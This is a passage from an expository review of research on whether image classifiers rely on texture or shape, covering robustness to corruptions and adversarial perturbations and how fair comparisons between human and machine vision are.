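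They used visual anagrams instead. A visual anagram is a set of 16 square tiles that shows one animal, such as a wolf, in one arrangement and a different animal, such as an elephant, in another. The two pictures share every patch of texture and every local shape that fits inside a tile, so they differ only in how the tiles are arranged.

A diffusion model generates both pictures at once, starting from random noise. At each step, it estimates what noise to remove from the current image to make it look like a wolf. It also estimates what noise to remove from the rearranged image to make that look like an elephant. The program moves the second estimate back into the original arrangement, adds it to the first and removes the combined noise. After many steps, the tiles form a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in the other.

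Doshi and colleagues made 72 such pairs from nine classes of animal. Their configural shape score is the share of pairs for which a network classifies both pictures correctly:

score = (1/N) · Σ [ 1 if f(x₁) = y₁ and f(x₂) = y₂, otherwise 0 ].

Here x₁ and x₂ are the two pictures in a pair, and y₁ and y₂ are the animals the program was told to draw. A network that guessed at random would succeed on about 1% of pairs. A network that used only the content of the tiles would give both pictures the same class and get at most one of them right. Becoming less sensitive to texture therefore can't raise this score by itself, although it can raise shape bias.

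| Network | Training | Pairs with both pictures right |
|---|---|---|
| BagNets | ImageNet labels | 1% to 6% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet labels | 17% |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet labels | 24% |
| DINOv2-B/14 | Images without labels | 61% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | Captioned images | 78% |
| EVA-CLIP G/14 | Captioned images | 78% |

People saw each picture for 750 milliseconds, followed by noise, and chose from nine icons. The best of the 86 networks came close to the human score. SigLIP recognised more than three times as many pairs as ViT-B/16, although the two have about the same accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs (75% and 76%).

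BagNets can detect the small patterns that form where two tiles meet, because their squares can cross the seams, but they scored close to chance on the anagrams. This suggests that the networks that solve the anagrams don't do so by using these patterns.

Doshi and colleagues also prevented each image patch in DINOv2 from exchanging information with patches more than one or two steps away. The score collapsed, especially when they did this in the middle layers. When they blocked only the nearby exchanges, the score hardly changed. The same interventions had less effect on ViT-B/16, whose score was already low.

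They also compared the internal values that networks produced for different pictures. In the last layers of EVA-CLIP, the values for two wolves made from different tiles were more alike than those for a wolf and an elephant made from the same tiles. In every layer of ResNet-50, the values were more alike for pictures made from the same tiles than for pictures of the same animal.

The configural shape score and shape bias are related, but neither is a good substitute for the other. Across the 86 networks, one accounted for only about 41% of the variation in the other. Training on repainted photographs raised shape bias considerably but barely raised the configural score.

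The anagrams cover only nine animals, all generated as paintings by one diffusion model. Networks had to choose among those nine, and the researchers took the animal named in the diffusion model's prompt as the correct class. That label is harder to dispute than a label for a cat with elephant skin, because the tiles in each arrangement are meant to show one animal.

### The difference that survives

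The original result for ResNet-50 is repeatable, but background texture and impure cues probably exaggerate the network's preference for texture. The network also recognises pure contours about as well as pure texture, so it is too simple to say that networks use texture while people use shape.

There is stronger evidence that people and machines differ in their use of global shape. ResNet-50 kept 83% of its accuracy when Burgert and colleagues shuffled large tiles, and it recognised only 17% of the anagram pairs, which can be told apart only by the arrangement of their tiles. Both results suggest it makes little use of how an object's parts are arranged. People kept 97% of their accuracy when the large tiles were shuffled, so they can do without the arrangement, but they can also use it when the parts alone aren't enough to identify the class. They also cope much better when an alteration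 breaks up the parts.

This difference applies mainly to networks trained in the standard way on ImageNet labels. It is much smaller for some networks trained on captioned images, such as CLIP in the suppression experiment and SigLIP on the anagrams. DINOv2, which was trained without captions or labels, is also well ahead of ResNet-50. A standard ResNet-50 and a modern one can share the same design, so the difference can't be a fixed property of convolutional networks.

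## Whether reliance on shape brings robustness

Training can change how much a classifier relies on shape, and many researchers have hoped that more reliance on shape would make it more robust. They have hoped for robustness both to adversarial attacks and to common corruptions, such as noise, blur, fog and heavy compression, which nobody designs to cause errors. These are separate claims, because a classifier can cope well with random noise and still fail under attack. Random noise almost never contains the pattern that an attacker would find.

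The usual test for corruptions is ImageNet-C, which Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich published in 2019. It applies 15 kinds of corruption, each at five strengths, to ImageNet photographs. The corrupted photographs keep their original labels, so this test also relies on the label-preservation assumption.

### Training on stylised photographs

The repainted ImageNet photographs on which the BagNets did badly form a dataset called Stylized-ImageNet. Geirhos and colleagues built it with styles from 79,434 paintings to find out whether ResNet-50 would learn to rely on shape once texture no longer indicated the class. They used a different style-transfer method from the one behind the cue-conflict images, so that a network couldn't score well on the cue-conflict test just by learning the quirks of one method.

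Training on these images raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 22% to 81%. The network's design stayed the same, so the change in training data must have caused the increase. The retrained network also performed better under added noise, altered contrast and most other distortions in the researchers' own tests, with blur as the exception. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that shape-based recognition is more robust because noise, rain and snow easily disrupt textures but leave an object's shape fairly stable.

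Their ImageNet-C results fit this explanation less well. The errors in the table are scaled so that AlexNet scores 100, and lower is better.

| Training images | Accuracy, unaltered | Mean corruption error | Gaussian noise | Defocus blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.1% | 76.7 | 79.8 | 74.7 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 60.2% | 77.3 | 71.2 | 88.8 |
| Both | 74.6% | 69.3 | 66.2 | 69.6 |
| Both, then ImageNet again | 76.7% | 73.8 | 75.9 | 71.7 |

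The network trained only on stylised images had a shape bias of 81%, but its mean error was slightly higher than the ordinary network's, partly because it was 16 points less accurate on uncorrupted images. The network trained on both sets did best, with lower errors than the ordinary one on 13 of the 15 corruptions.

Adding stylised images to the training set improves resistance to corruptions. But these images also contain a much wider variety of colours and surface patterns, which might explain the improvement. Geirhos and colleagues did not test any of these networks with adversarial attacks, so we can't conclude anything about adversarial robustness from their results.

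### Raising shape bias without adding styles

Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues tested the two explanations against each other in *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?* (2021). They used edge maps, black-and-white images of an object's contours, which remove texture without adding variety of style. Edge maps should therefore improve robustness if shape bias is the cause.

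The researchers trained ResNet-18 networks on 20 ImageNet classes. One network learned only from ordinary photographs. Each of the others learned first from one kind of altered image and then from a mixture that included ordinary photographs. All of them reached about 87% accuracy on unaltered photographs, so a difference in starting accuracy doesn't complicate these results as it does the earlier ones.

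They then tested the networks on 100 cue-conflict images whose shape and texture both belonged to the 20 classes. The shape bias in the table comes from applying the usual formula to their counts.

| Altered images used in training | Shape answers | Texture answers | Shape bias | Mean accuracy on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 39 | 22% | 64.7% |
| Stylised photographs | 34 | 2 | 94% | 77.6% |
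| Edge maps | 46 | 15 | 75% | 62.0% |
| Stylised edge maps | 55 | 6 | 90% | 71.8% |
| Edge maps, then stylised photographs | 62 | 5 | 93% | 71.6% |
| Stylised edge maps blended with photographs | 22 | 13 | 63% | 79.0% |

Training on edge maps quadrupled the number of shape answers but slightly lowered accuracy on corrupted images. Adding styles to the edge maps raised that accuracy by almost ten points. The most robust network was trained on images that blended stylised edge maps with the original photographs, and it gave fewer shape answers than any other network trained on altered images. Styles taken from other ImageNet photographs worked nearly as well as styles from paintings. Mummadi and colleagues conclude that the variety of styles produces the robustness and that the higher shape bias is mostly a by-product.

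One of their comparisons depends on how shape bias is measured. They describe the network trained on edge maps as more shape-biased than the one trained on stylised photographs, because it gave more shape answers and lost more accuracy when they shuffled the tiles of an image. By the usual ratio, the edge-map network is less shape-biased, at 75% against 94%. It clearly relied more on shape than the ordinary network did by either measure, but it wasn't more robust in general.

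This is causal evidence, because the researchers changed the training while keeping the network's design and ordinary accuracy nearly constant. It shows that a higher shape bias isn't enough to make a network resist corruptions, but it doesn't rule out that shape can help. A network that relies on sharp lines might fail when blur removes them or noise adds false ones, while a network that uses shape in another way might not. The main experiment was also small, though Mummadi and colleagues extended it to 200 classes and to larger networks.

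In another experiment, they took a network trained on ordinary photographs and froze its filters. They then adjusted only the scale and offset of its internal features, using images with one kind of corruption. Accuracy on images with Gaussian blur rose from 43% to 77%. When they made the same adjustment using stylised photographs, the number of shape answers on 400 cue-conflict images rose from 63 to 130. The ordinary network had apparently already learned features useful for recognising blurred images and shapes, but gave them little weight. The method isn't a practical defence against corruption because it requires training on the same corruption used in the test.

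### Where texture bias comes from

Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, also found that networks represent shape but use it little in their answers. They trained a simple linear classifier on the values from AlexNet's last convolutional layer. It identified the shape in cue-conflict images 77.9% of the time and the texture 65.6% of the time, although AlexNet's own answers usually followed texture. At the corresponding stage of ResNet-50, the figures were 66.2% for shape and 80.9% for texture.

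Convolutional networks can also learn shape when the labels require it. Hermann and colleagues trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 on Navon figures, which are large letters made of small copies of another letter. Both networks learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small ones. The researchers therefore looked for the cause of texture bias in ImageNet training.

Random cropping is one cause of models' reliance on texture. Developers commonly train models on randomly chosen parts of each photograph, some as small as 8% of it. A small crop can cut off most of an animal's outline but still show plenty of fur. When Hermann and colleagues used central crops instead, ResNet-50's shape bias rose from 19.5% to 28.4%, though its accuracy fell from 76.6% to 70.7%.

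They then kept random crops and made a series of cumulative changes to the training. The sketches in the table are human drawings of the ImageNet classes.

| Change to training | Shape bias | Accuracy, photographs | Accuracy, sketches |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.5% | 76.6% | 22.4% |
| Distort colours | 25.8% | 76.9% | 28.1% |
| Add blur | 30.7% | 76.8% | 29.0% |
| Add noise | 36.1% | 75.9% | 29.8% |
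| Crops cover at least 64% of the image | 48.7% | 73.5% | 30.9% |
| Apply the distortions more often | 55.2% | 72.0% | 30.4% |
| Train three times as long | 62.2% | 71.1% | 30.5% |

These changes more than tripled shape bias without any style transfer. However, the last two changes raised shape bias by 13.5 points without improving accuracy on sketches. Most of the gain in sketch accuracy came with the first change, when shape bias was only 26%.

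The training objective mattered less than these changes to the images. A ResNet-50 trained with SimCLR, a form of contrastive learning, had a shape bias of 37.0%, compared with 21.9% for one trained on labels in the usual way. But SimCLR also distorts and blurs its training images. When Hermann and colleagues trained a network on labels using the same distortions, its shape bias was 40.4%. Among other methods that learn without labels, predicting how far an image has been rotated gave 32.3%, and learning to match altered copies of one image gave 14.4%.

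Changing the network's design had little effect on shape bias in these tests. Replacing convolution with a local form of attention, the mechanism that transformers use, lowered it from 23.2% to 20.2%. CORnet-S, a network designed to resemble the primate visual system, scored 20.3%.

These experiments are good causal evidence about texture bias but weaker evidence about robustness. Hermann and colleagues tested the networks on sketches and stylised photographs, where texture is missing or misleading, so higher accuracy on these images is close to another measure of shape use. Corruption tests would be hard to interpret for these networks, because ImageNet-C includes blur and noise and the networks had trained on both.

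### What adversarial training does to shape bias

Adversarial training raises shape bias, though that is not its purpose. Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs*, compared ordinary versions of three networks with versions adversarially trained on ImageNet with an L2 budget of 3. In each cell of the table, the ordinary version comes first. The last two columns include only photographs that both versions had classified correctly before any alteration.

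| Network | Shape bias | Accuracy under attack | Corrupted images | Silhouettes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 26% → 65% | 0.2% → 22.3% | 35.1% → 44.9% | 7.7% → 9.3% |
| GoogLeNet | 25% → 66% | 0.1% → 31.2% | 58.3% → 38.8% | 10.2% → 24.1% |
| ResNet-50 | 22% → 70% | 0.4% → 36.1% | 56.9% → 48.8% | 4.0% → 22.3% |

All three networks became much more shape-biased and more resistant to attack, but GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 became worse at handling corruptions. Shape bias therefore doesn't reliably predict corruption robustness. Burgert and colleagues similarly conclude from earlier research that neither shape bias nor texture bias reliably predicts how well a network generalises.

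The results show that adversarial training makes networks both more robust to adversarial attacks and more reliant on shape, but not that relying on shape makes a network harder to attack. Adversarial training could raise robustness directly and shift networks towards shape as a side effect, because perturbations within the allowed size can easily reverse many fine surface patterns.

In *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks*, Zhang and Zhu (2019) provide some evidence that one of the two effects can occur without the other. They trained ResNet-18 networks with attacks of different strengths and tested them on photographs whose textures they had replaced by style transfer. Their datasets included Caltech-256, which has 257 classes of photographs, and Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes.

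Adversarially trained networks are less accurate on unaltered photographs, so Zhang and Zhu included as a control an "underfit" network, which was trained without adversarial examples but was similarly inaccurate. The stylised scores in the table count only photographs that the network had classified correctly before they were stylised.

| Training | Caltech-256, under attack | Caltech-256, stylised | Tiny ImageNet, under attack | Tiny ImageNet, stylised |
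|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0% | 16.8% | 0.01% | 7.3% |
| Underfit | 0% | 9.8% | 0.01% | 7.2% |
| Adversarial, L-infinity budget 1 | 1.7% | 22.1% | 0.2% | 18.3% |
| Adversarial, L-infinity budget 8 | 31.2% | 19.8% | 14.3% | 18.8% |

The weakest adversarial training, with a budget of 1, brought nearly all the improvement on stylised photographs but hardly any robustness to the test attack, which had a larger budget. On Caltech-256, the much more robust network did slightly worse on stylised photographs than the weakly trained one. The weakly trained networks may still have resisted changes as small as those in their training. But a network can become much less dependent on texture while remaining easy to fool with larger changes.

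Zhang and Zhu found a closer connection when they pushed each pixel towards its lowest or highest value, which removes some texture but keeps contours. Networks with higher accuracy under attack were generally less affected by this change. A third factor, such as lower sensitivity to small differences in brightness, could explain this correlation.

Chen and colleagues looked for such a factor inside the networks. The first filters of the adversarially trained AlexNet were visibly smoother than those of the ordinary one. Its first layer responded almost identically to clean and slightly noisy photographs, while the ordinary AlexNet let much of the noise through. The team measured smoothness by total variation, the sum of the differences between neighbouring values in a filter. With adversarial training, the average over all layers fell from 110 to 64 in AlexNet and from 37 to 23 in GoogLeNet,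 but rose slightly in ResNet-50, from 18 to 20. Smoother filters can therefore explain only part of the effect.

They also found that many units in the robust networks detected simple colours and textures rather than objects. A network can give shape answers to cue-conflict images without having units that specialise in shape.

### A simulated course of visual development

Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, tried to raise shape bias and robustness together by imitating how human sight matures. Newborns see blurred images with little colour and can't detect faint contrasts. The researchers combined published measurements of human vision from birth to age 25 and used them to alter the training images, which gradually became normal as training went on. In the balanced version of the method, each pass through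 the training data represented two months of life.

Three aspects of the images changed over time:

- Sharpness: a blur filter became weaker as simulated eyesight improved.
- Colour: each image began in grey and slowly gained its full colours.
- Contrast: the program split each image into waves of different widths, deleted the weak ones and rebuilt the image from the rest. The threshold for deletion fell with age.

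On ecoset, a collection of 1.5 million photographs in 565 everyday classes, ordinary training gave ResNet-50 a shape bias of 34%. Three versions of the developmental training raised it to 70%, 83% and 90%. The first also raised accuracy from 63.0% to 65.0%, while the balanced version lowered it by 4.3 points. When Lu and colleagues trained the network on the balanced version's images in random order, shape bias was lower than with the chronological order, so the order had an effect in addition to that of the altered images.

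The balanced version also resisted 16 kinds of image degradation better than the ordinary network. When the degradation was strongest, it was about twice as accurate under noise, blur and bad weather. Its training included blurred images but no added noise, so training on noisy images can't explain the improvement under noise.

In its adversarial tests, accuracy under projected gradient descent rose from 11% for the ordinary network to 39%, and accuracy under the single-step attack used on the panda rose from 17% to 40%. The largest budget in both tests was 0.001. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is about a quarter of one step on the colour scale of an ordinary image file, and about one sixteenth of the usual ImageNet budget of 4/255. The results therefore don't show how the network would perform at the usual budget.

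Lu and colleagues also report success against "black-box attacks", but these consisted of random noise and didn't search for errors, so they are better understood as corruption tests. Adversarially trained networks did well against the gradient-based attacks, but they did worse than the developmental network against this noise and had a lower shape bias.

Across the three developmental versions, robustness mostly increased with shape bias. This is only a correlation, because the same changes to the training images could have caused both. The comparison also used only one trained network per version.

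Another of their tests suggests that a network can have a high shape bias without being good at recognising whole shapes. IllusionBench images contain simple shapes, such as a guitar or a teapot, hidden in the layout of scenes such as forests and cities. The most shape-biased developmental network named the hidden shape in 36.2% of the images, compared with 8.7% for an ordinary ResNet-50. A ResNet-50 trained on stylised images managed only 14.3%, despite its high shape bias on cue-conflict images. Doshi and colleagues' visual anagrams gave a similar result. If stylised training mostly teaches networks to ignore texture, its effects on robustness are weak evidence about whether recognising whole shapes makes networks more robust.

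### Shape or low frequencies

Many of these training methods also change which spatial frequencies a network uses. Spatial frequency is how quickly brightness varies across an image. Broad areas of light and dark have low frequencies, while fur, sharp edges and pixel noise have high ones. A network that relies on low frequencies tends to ignore both fine texture and fine noise, so it could appear shape-biased and robust without recognising shapes any better.

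Several findings fit this explanation. Adding blur or noise to training images hides fine detail, and both raised shape bias in experiments by Hermann and colleagues. Chen and colleagues found smoother filters in two of their robust networks, and these filters also let less fine detail through. Edge maps, by contrast, emphasise shape through sharp lines, which contain high frequencies, and they raised shape bias without improving corruption robustness. Geirhos and colleagues suggested that their stylised network was weak on blurred images because paintings contain a lot of fine detail and the network had come to rely on sharp edges.

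Lu and colleagues argue that low frequencies are only part of the explanation. When they trained networks with only some of the three developmental changes, blur alone raised shape bias from 34% to 41%, while the contrast change alone raised it to 73% and improved robustness more than any other single change. They point out that weak low-frequency waves carry little information about shape, whereas strong ones outline the main structure of a scene.

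But their comparison doesn't fully separate the two explanations. In most photographs, the high-frequency waves are also the weakest, so deleting weak waves removes much of the fine detail. Human contrast sensitivity also matures more slowly than sharpness, so the contrast change affected the images for longer. And the ordinary network was already trained on some blurred images, so extra blur had less to add. A cleaner test would remove the same frequencies from two sets of training images for the same length of time, but make shape informative about the class in only one set.

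## What biases an evaluation toward human perception

Much of the research on texture and shape treats the human preference for shape as a goal for machines. That can be a sound choice, for example when a program describes photographs to blind users. The right class for each photograph is then the one a sighted person would see, and a classifier that relies on texture rather than shape fails at the task. Choosing a human standard means deciding which answers are correct, and here the users' needs justify that decision.

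A test procedure can also favour people for reasons unrelated to which answers are correct. Suppose a tester shows a square of coloured noise to a person and to a classifier trained on ImageNet. The person answers "noise", but the classifier has to choose one of 1,000 object labels, so it can't be right. The tester learns nothing about how the classifier processes the image, because the error follows from the list of labels. This bias is a fault whether or not the human standard suits the task.

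### Performance and competence

*Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) borrows a distinction that Noam Chomsky introduced into linguistics. Competence is what a system knows, and performance is what it does when tested. An English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" by mistake still knows the past tense of "swim". Most people can't follow a sentence with several clauses nested inside one another, because it exceeds their working memory, even though they know the grammar. But someone who speaks only English and can't follow Mandarin lacks the knowledge.

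Psychologists use the distinction to compare minds that can't take the same test. Babies drop their toys as if they didn't know that things fall, but they also have poor control of their hands. When researchers put on puppet shows in which an object floated without support, babies stared longer than they did at an object resting on a surface, as if the floating surprised them. Allowing for such limits can also confirm that two minds differ. Chimpanzees can't pronounce English, so researchers raised one, Nim Chimpsky, among people who taught him American Sign Language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar, and his vocal tract can't explain the failure because signing doesn't require speech.

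A species-fair comparison puts people and machines under equivalent constraints. Firestone describes three ways to do it:

- Limit machines like people, for example by blurring images as the eye does before the network receives them.
- Limit people like machines, for example by making them choose from the network's list of classes.
- Adapt the task to each side, even if that means using different images.

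Psychologists routinely adapt tasks to their subjects, rewarding rats with water, children with stickers and adults with money. In vision, Shimon Ullman and colleagues cut photographs down to the smallest patch that people could still recognise, such as the cockpit and wheel of an airplane. When the patches shrank further, people's accuracy collapsed, while networks' accuracy on the same patches declined gradually. Ullman's group concluded that people, unlike networks, recognise objects by discrete features. But the patches came from experiments on people. When Christina Funke and colleagues repeated the procedure with patches based on a network's own answers, the network's accuracy also fell sharply.

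Firestone accepts that people and networks differ in which patches they need, though he considers this a shallower difference. This difference may matter more for a robustness test, because the features a classifier relies on determine which alterations change its answer.

Firestone uses an experiment by Kim, Ricci and Serre (2018) to show that the distinction need not excuse every failure. They trained nine convolutional networks to judge whether two simple shapes were the same or different, and all nine stayed at or near chance. On one of these problems, people needed about six examples, while the best network was still not significantly above chance after a million. Human eyesight can't explain why people did better, and both sides had the same two answers to choose from. Funke's group did get a network to solve such problems, using methods Firestone calls inefficient, so the remaining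 difference is how much training each side needs.

Funke and colleagues set out their own advice as a checklist in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* (2021):

1. Isolate the property that the comparison is about.
2. Align the conditions for people and machines.
3. Separate the mechanisms that a task requires from those that are merely enough to solve it.
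4. Test whether a finding holds beyond the original images and conditions.
5. Resist the human point of view when interpreting the results.

Evaluators can also overestimate a machine by assuming that it solves a task the way people do. People seem to judge whether an outline is closed by following it all the way round, but doing well on this task doesn't show that a network takes in the whole outline. Funke's group found that a BagNet, which can only combine evidence from small squares of the image, also did well.

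### An inflated picture of people

A comparison can also go wrong because the tester scores nonhumans against an exaggerated idea of human ability. Buckner (2021), in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, calls this "anthropofabulation" and takes the idea from research on animals. In some studies, children sat on a familiar adult's lap and interacted with members of their own species, while chimpanzees sat behind Plexiglas and interacted with human strangers. Researchers overlooked the difference because they assumed that human skill didn't depend on such help.

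Buckner applies the charge to the complaint that networks need far more training examples than people do. Buckner suggests counting an infant's ten minutes with a new toy as tens of thousands of examples rather than one. Human vision takes in roughly 10 to 12 distinct images a second, or 6,000 to 7,200 in ten minutes, and the brain replays memories during sleep. The estimate is loose, since views a tenth of a second apart differ very little, but a count of one is clearly too low.

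People mislabel some CIFAR-10 photographs even without an attack, so reading a robust accuracy of 75% as 25 points below human performance wrongly assumes that people would score 100%. The comparison should use people's measured score on the same test.

People and networks may also be answering different questions. In an earlier draft of *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligences*, Buckner objects that critics compare a network's quick, intuitive judgment with a person's considered one. An inkblot can look like a duck although nobody thinks it is one. A standard classifier has no separate output for "looks like a duck but isn't", and Buckner notes that young children and adult chimpanzees also find this distinction hard.

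He goes further and argues that a network's answer to an adversarial example may not be a mistake, because non-robust features also help to predict the class of new images. That is a good reason not to dismiss the network's ability to classify images, but a picture of a cat altered so that the network labels it a deer still shows a cat.

Buckner also sees a weakness in appeals to competence. Critics can always demand "real" or "genuine" recognition and raise the standard whenever a machine meets it. Defenders can attribute any failure to performance rather than competence. Both sides need to say in advance which result would count against them.

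### Attacks aimed only at the machine

An ordinary attack favours people in two ways. It uses the classifier's gradients to search only for the classifier's errors, and its budget is meant to limit the changes to ones that don't matter to people. A person who names the altered image correctly has therefore resisted an attack designed for a different system.

Nobody can run the same search on a person. Elsayed and colleagues point out that many attacks need the network's structure and parameters, which nobody has for a brain. Researchers can only build images that fool known networks and hope that they also fool people. Because people have been tested only with these indirect attacks, any score for people under attack is an upper estimate, probably a much looser one than AutoAttack gives for a network.

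People may fail to notice a change to an image because the screen doesn't display it or because the eye blurs it away. Firestone argues that this failure is no evidence about how people classify what they see. One correction is to pass the network's input through a model of the eye. He cites work in which a human-like fovea (the sharp centre of vision) or a first layer modelled on the visual cortex made networks more robust to distortions and other alterations, including adversarial ones.

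Eyesight can't fully explain the difference, though. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers) points to attacks that change an object's colours or turn it to an unusual angle. People see these changes clearly and still name the object, so the difference must also lie in how people and machines use visible information.

### Viewing time

With unlimited time, people can look at an image again and use the brain's many feedback connections, whereas the networks in most of these tests process it once, from input to output. Long viewing therefore favours people. When an image is only flashed briefly, people make mistakes even on unaltered images, which favours machines. Testers can correct for this by measuring people at several viewing times.

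Elsayed and colleagues showed 38 people each picture for less than a tenth of a second, followed by ten noise patterns of 20 milliseconds each. The participants pressed one of two buttons to choose between cat and dog, spider and snake, or broccoli and cabbage. The researchers had altered some pictures so that ten networks would give the other class in the pair. In front of the networks, they placed a layer that blurred the edges of the picture as the eye does.

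Lower accuracy on these pictures might only mean that added noise makes any picture harder to recognise. As a control, the researchers flipped the same noise upside down before adding it. The flipped noise has the same strength and texture but no longer lines up with the animal or vegetable. It changed fewer than 1.5% of the answers from two networks that weren't used to design the attack. The table counts the people who were less accurate on the attacked pictures than on each kind of comparison picture.

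| Pair | People tested | Less accurate than on unaltered pictures | Less accurate than with the flipped pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat or dog | 35 | 29 | 22 |
| Spider or snake | 24 | 19 | 16 |
| Broccoli or cabbage | 32 | 21 | 23 |

Averaged over all trials, the difference from the flipped pattern was statistically significant for the pets and vegetables (p < 0.001) and borderline for the spiders and snakes (p = 0.05), but it was small. Dujmović and colleagues report that human accuracy fell by less than 10% from unaltered to attacked pictures. The attacks succeeded 57% to 89% of the time on the two networks not used to design them.

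Another condition gives better evidence that the pattern pushed people towards a particular class. The researchers altered pictures that belonged to neither class, with a budget of 40 steps out of 255 instead of 32. Someone might see an airplane altered towards "dog" and have to answer "cat" or "dog". If the alteration had only damaged the picture, people should have chosen the targeted class half the time. They chose it significantly more often than that for all three pairs of classes.

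Elsayed and colleagues give two possible reasons why the same pictures generally don't fool people who have unlimited time. Feedback in the brain may make people more robust. Alternatively, people may be just as vulnerable, but to attacks nobody knows how to build, because those designed on networks without feedback don't carry over to people. Their experiment can't tell which explanation is right.

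### Labels and the list of classes

If people supply both the labels and the list of classes, the test starts from distinctions that people already make. A fixed list disadvantages a network most when the image shows none of the listed objects, because the network must still choose one. Giving the network a "none of these" output or requiring people to choose from the same list would correct this.

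In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) recruited 1,800 people online for eight experiments. In most of them, they told participants that a machine had named each picture and asked them to guess the name. Many of the pictures were "fooling images", patterns of bars, blobs or coloured static that look like nothing in particular but that a network confidently assigns to a class such as "crossword puzzle" or "bagel". Others were photographs, digits and computer models of solid objects that attackers had altered.

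In the first experiment, people saw 48 fooling images, each with the network's label and a label taken at random from the other images. They picked the network's label 74% of the time, and 98% of the participants picked it more than half the time. In another version, people answered the question "What is this?" by choosing from all 48 labels. Even then, 90% of them picked the network's label more often than chance would predict.

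Zhou and Firestone claim that people can often tell what a network's answer is based on, so the answer is less alien than it first appears. They don't claim that people spontaneously recognised a bagel in a yellow blob, and they compare the task to saying which animal a cloud looks like. They also doubt that anyone would see a gibbon in the altered panda, even if "gibbon" were one of only two options.

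### Scoring

A figure such as 90% can be a percentage of people, pictures or answers. Dujmović and colleagues reanalysed the same data to calculate how often the average person chose the network's label. The table compares the two scoring methods.

| Pictures and options | People who agreed above chance | Average agreement | Agreement by guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fooling images, network's label or a random one | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
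| Fooling images, network's first or second choice | 91% | 61.6% | 50% |
| Fooling images, guess the network's label from 48 | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Fooling images, "What is this?", 48 labels | 90% | 10.0% | 2.1% |
| Coloured static, choose one of eight images | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Altered digits, nine labels | 89% | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Photographs with an altered corner, two labels | 87% | 73.5% | 50% |
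| Altered solid objects, two labels | 83% | 59.6% | 50% |

The gap is widest with 48 labels. Someone who guesses at random should match the network on one image in 48, so Zhou and Firestone counted everyone with two or more matches, and half of those with exactly one, as agreeing with the network. A guesser has a 26.4% chance of two or more matches and a 37.2% chance of exactly one, so this rule would count about 45% of guessers (26.4% + 37.2%/2) as agreeing. None of the 335 participants in the two experiments with 48 labels matched the network on half the images.

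Both scores are accurate. The count of people shows that the agreement isn't luck, because 90% is far above 45%, but on average people and the network still disagreed on nine images out of ten. A score that counts people therefore overstates how alike people and the network are, so a tester should report the average too.

The agreement was also concentrated in certain images. One fooling image looked like a chain-link fence, and people labelled it as one, but for 21 of the 48 images agreement was at or below chance. When Dujmović and colleagues ranked the labels for each image by how many people chose them, the network's label came ninth or tenth on average, whereas guessing would put it between 24th and 25th. Buckner relied on the original study when he wrote that people predict a network's labels with high accuracy, which is roughly right when they choose between two labels but not when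 they choose among 48.

### The wrong answers on offer

In a multiple-choice test, the wrong options can affect people's answers as much as the image does. Dujmović and colleagues chose ten of the 48 fooling images and asked 200 new people to pick one of four labels for each. Half of them saw the network's label with three random ones. For the other half, the researchers chose three wrong labels for objects that shared a visible feature with the image. One image, which the network labels a volcano, contains a glowing orange curve, so this group's other options were a lighter, a missile and a table lamp.

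People chose the network's label 49.8% of the time when the wrong labels were random and 28.5% of the time when they were tempting, compared with 25% for guessing. The effect size d fell from 1.54 to 0.30, where d is the distance from chance divided by the standard deviation of people's scores. The network had labelled each of these images with over 99% confidence, even though all of the tempting labels were among its 1,000 classes. People seem to have used a colour or a curve to rule out implausible options, which falls far short of identifying the class.

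Zhou and Firestone anticipated part of this objection. In their second experiment, the wrong option was the network's second choice, such as "pretzel" for an image it called a bagel, and average agreement fell from 74% to 62%. But the network's second choice may not be the label that tempts people most.

The alternative labels offered to people bias how often they agree with the network. Agreement is easy when the alternatives are random and hard when they are chosen to look plausible to people. Random alternatives are enough to test whether people notice anything the network uses, but testing whether people could identify the class requires plausible ones. A tester who doesn't want to choose between the two can offer a long list of labels and report where people rank the network's label.

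The choice of images matters just as much. In four further experiments, Dujmović and colleagues found the following:

- For the same ten classes, they compared the fooling images that people had judged most and least like the class. The network was equally confident about both sets. People chose its label well above chance for the first set (d = 2.01) and below chance for the second (d = 0.99 in the other direction).
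- With ten labels, agreement was about 26% for images that fooled an ImageNet network but close to the 10% expected from guessing for images that fooled an MNIST network.
- They made their own static images to fool AlexNet and ResNet-18, and asked people which of three showed a named class. People were at chance, and no single image did better.
- They selected 20 images that fooled at least nine of ten networks. Agreement was well above chance with random wrong labels (d = 1.87) and slightly below it with tempting ones (d = 0.31 in the other direction).

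Zhou and Firestone conjectured that if an attack is visible, works on many systems and fools networks that are otherwise as accurate as people, its images will tend to look like the target class to people. The 20 images in the last result resembled the target class more than they resembled a random class, but not more than they resembled other classes with a similar colour or shape, so they support only a weak form of the conjecture.

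### The answer format

A network outputs a probability for every class, but a person who names an object gives one word. Naming can therefore hide small effects on people and make them look more robust than they are. Firestone imagines two people looking at Michelangelo's *David*. One says "man" and the other says "marble", though each might have given the other's answer second. Many networks label a teapot with a golf ball's texture "golf ball", and people might well give that as their second answer. Asking people for a ranked list would bring their answers closer to the format of a network's output.

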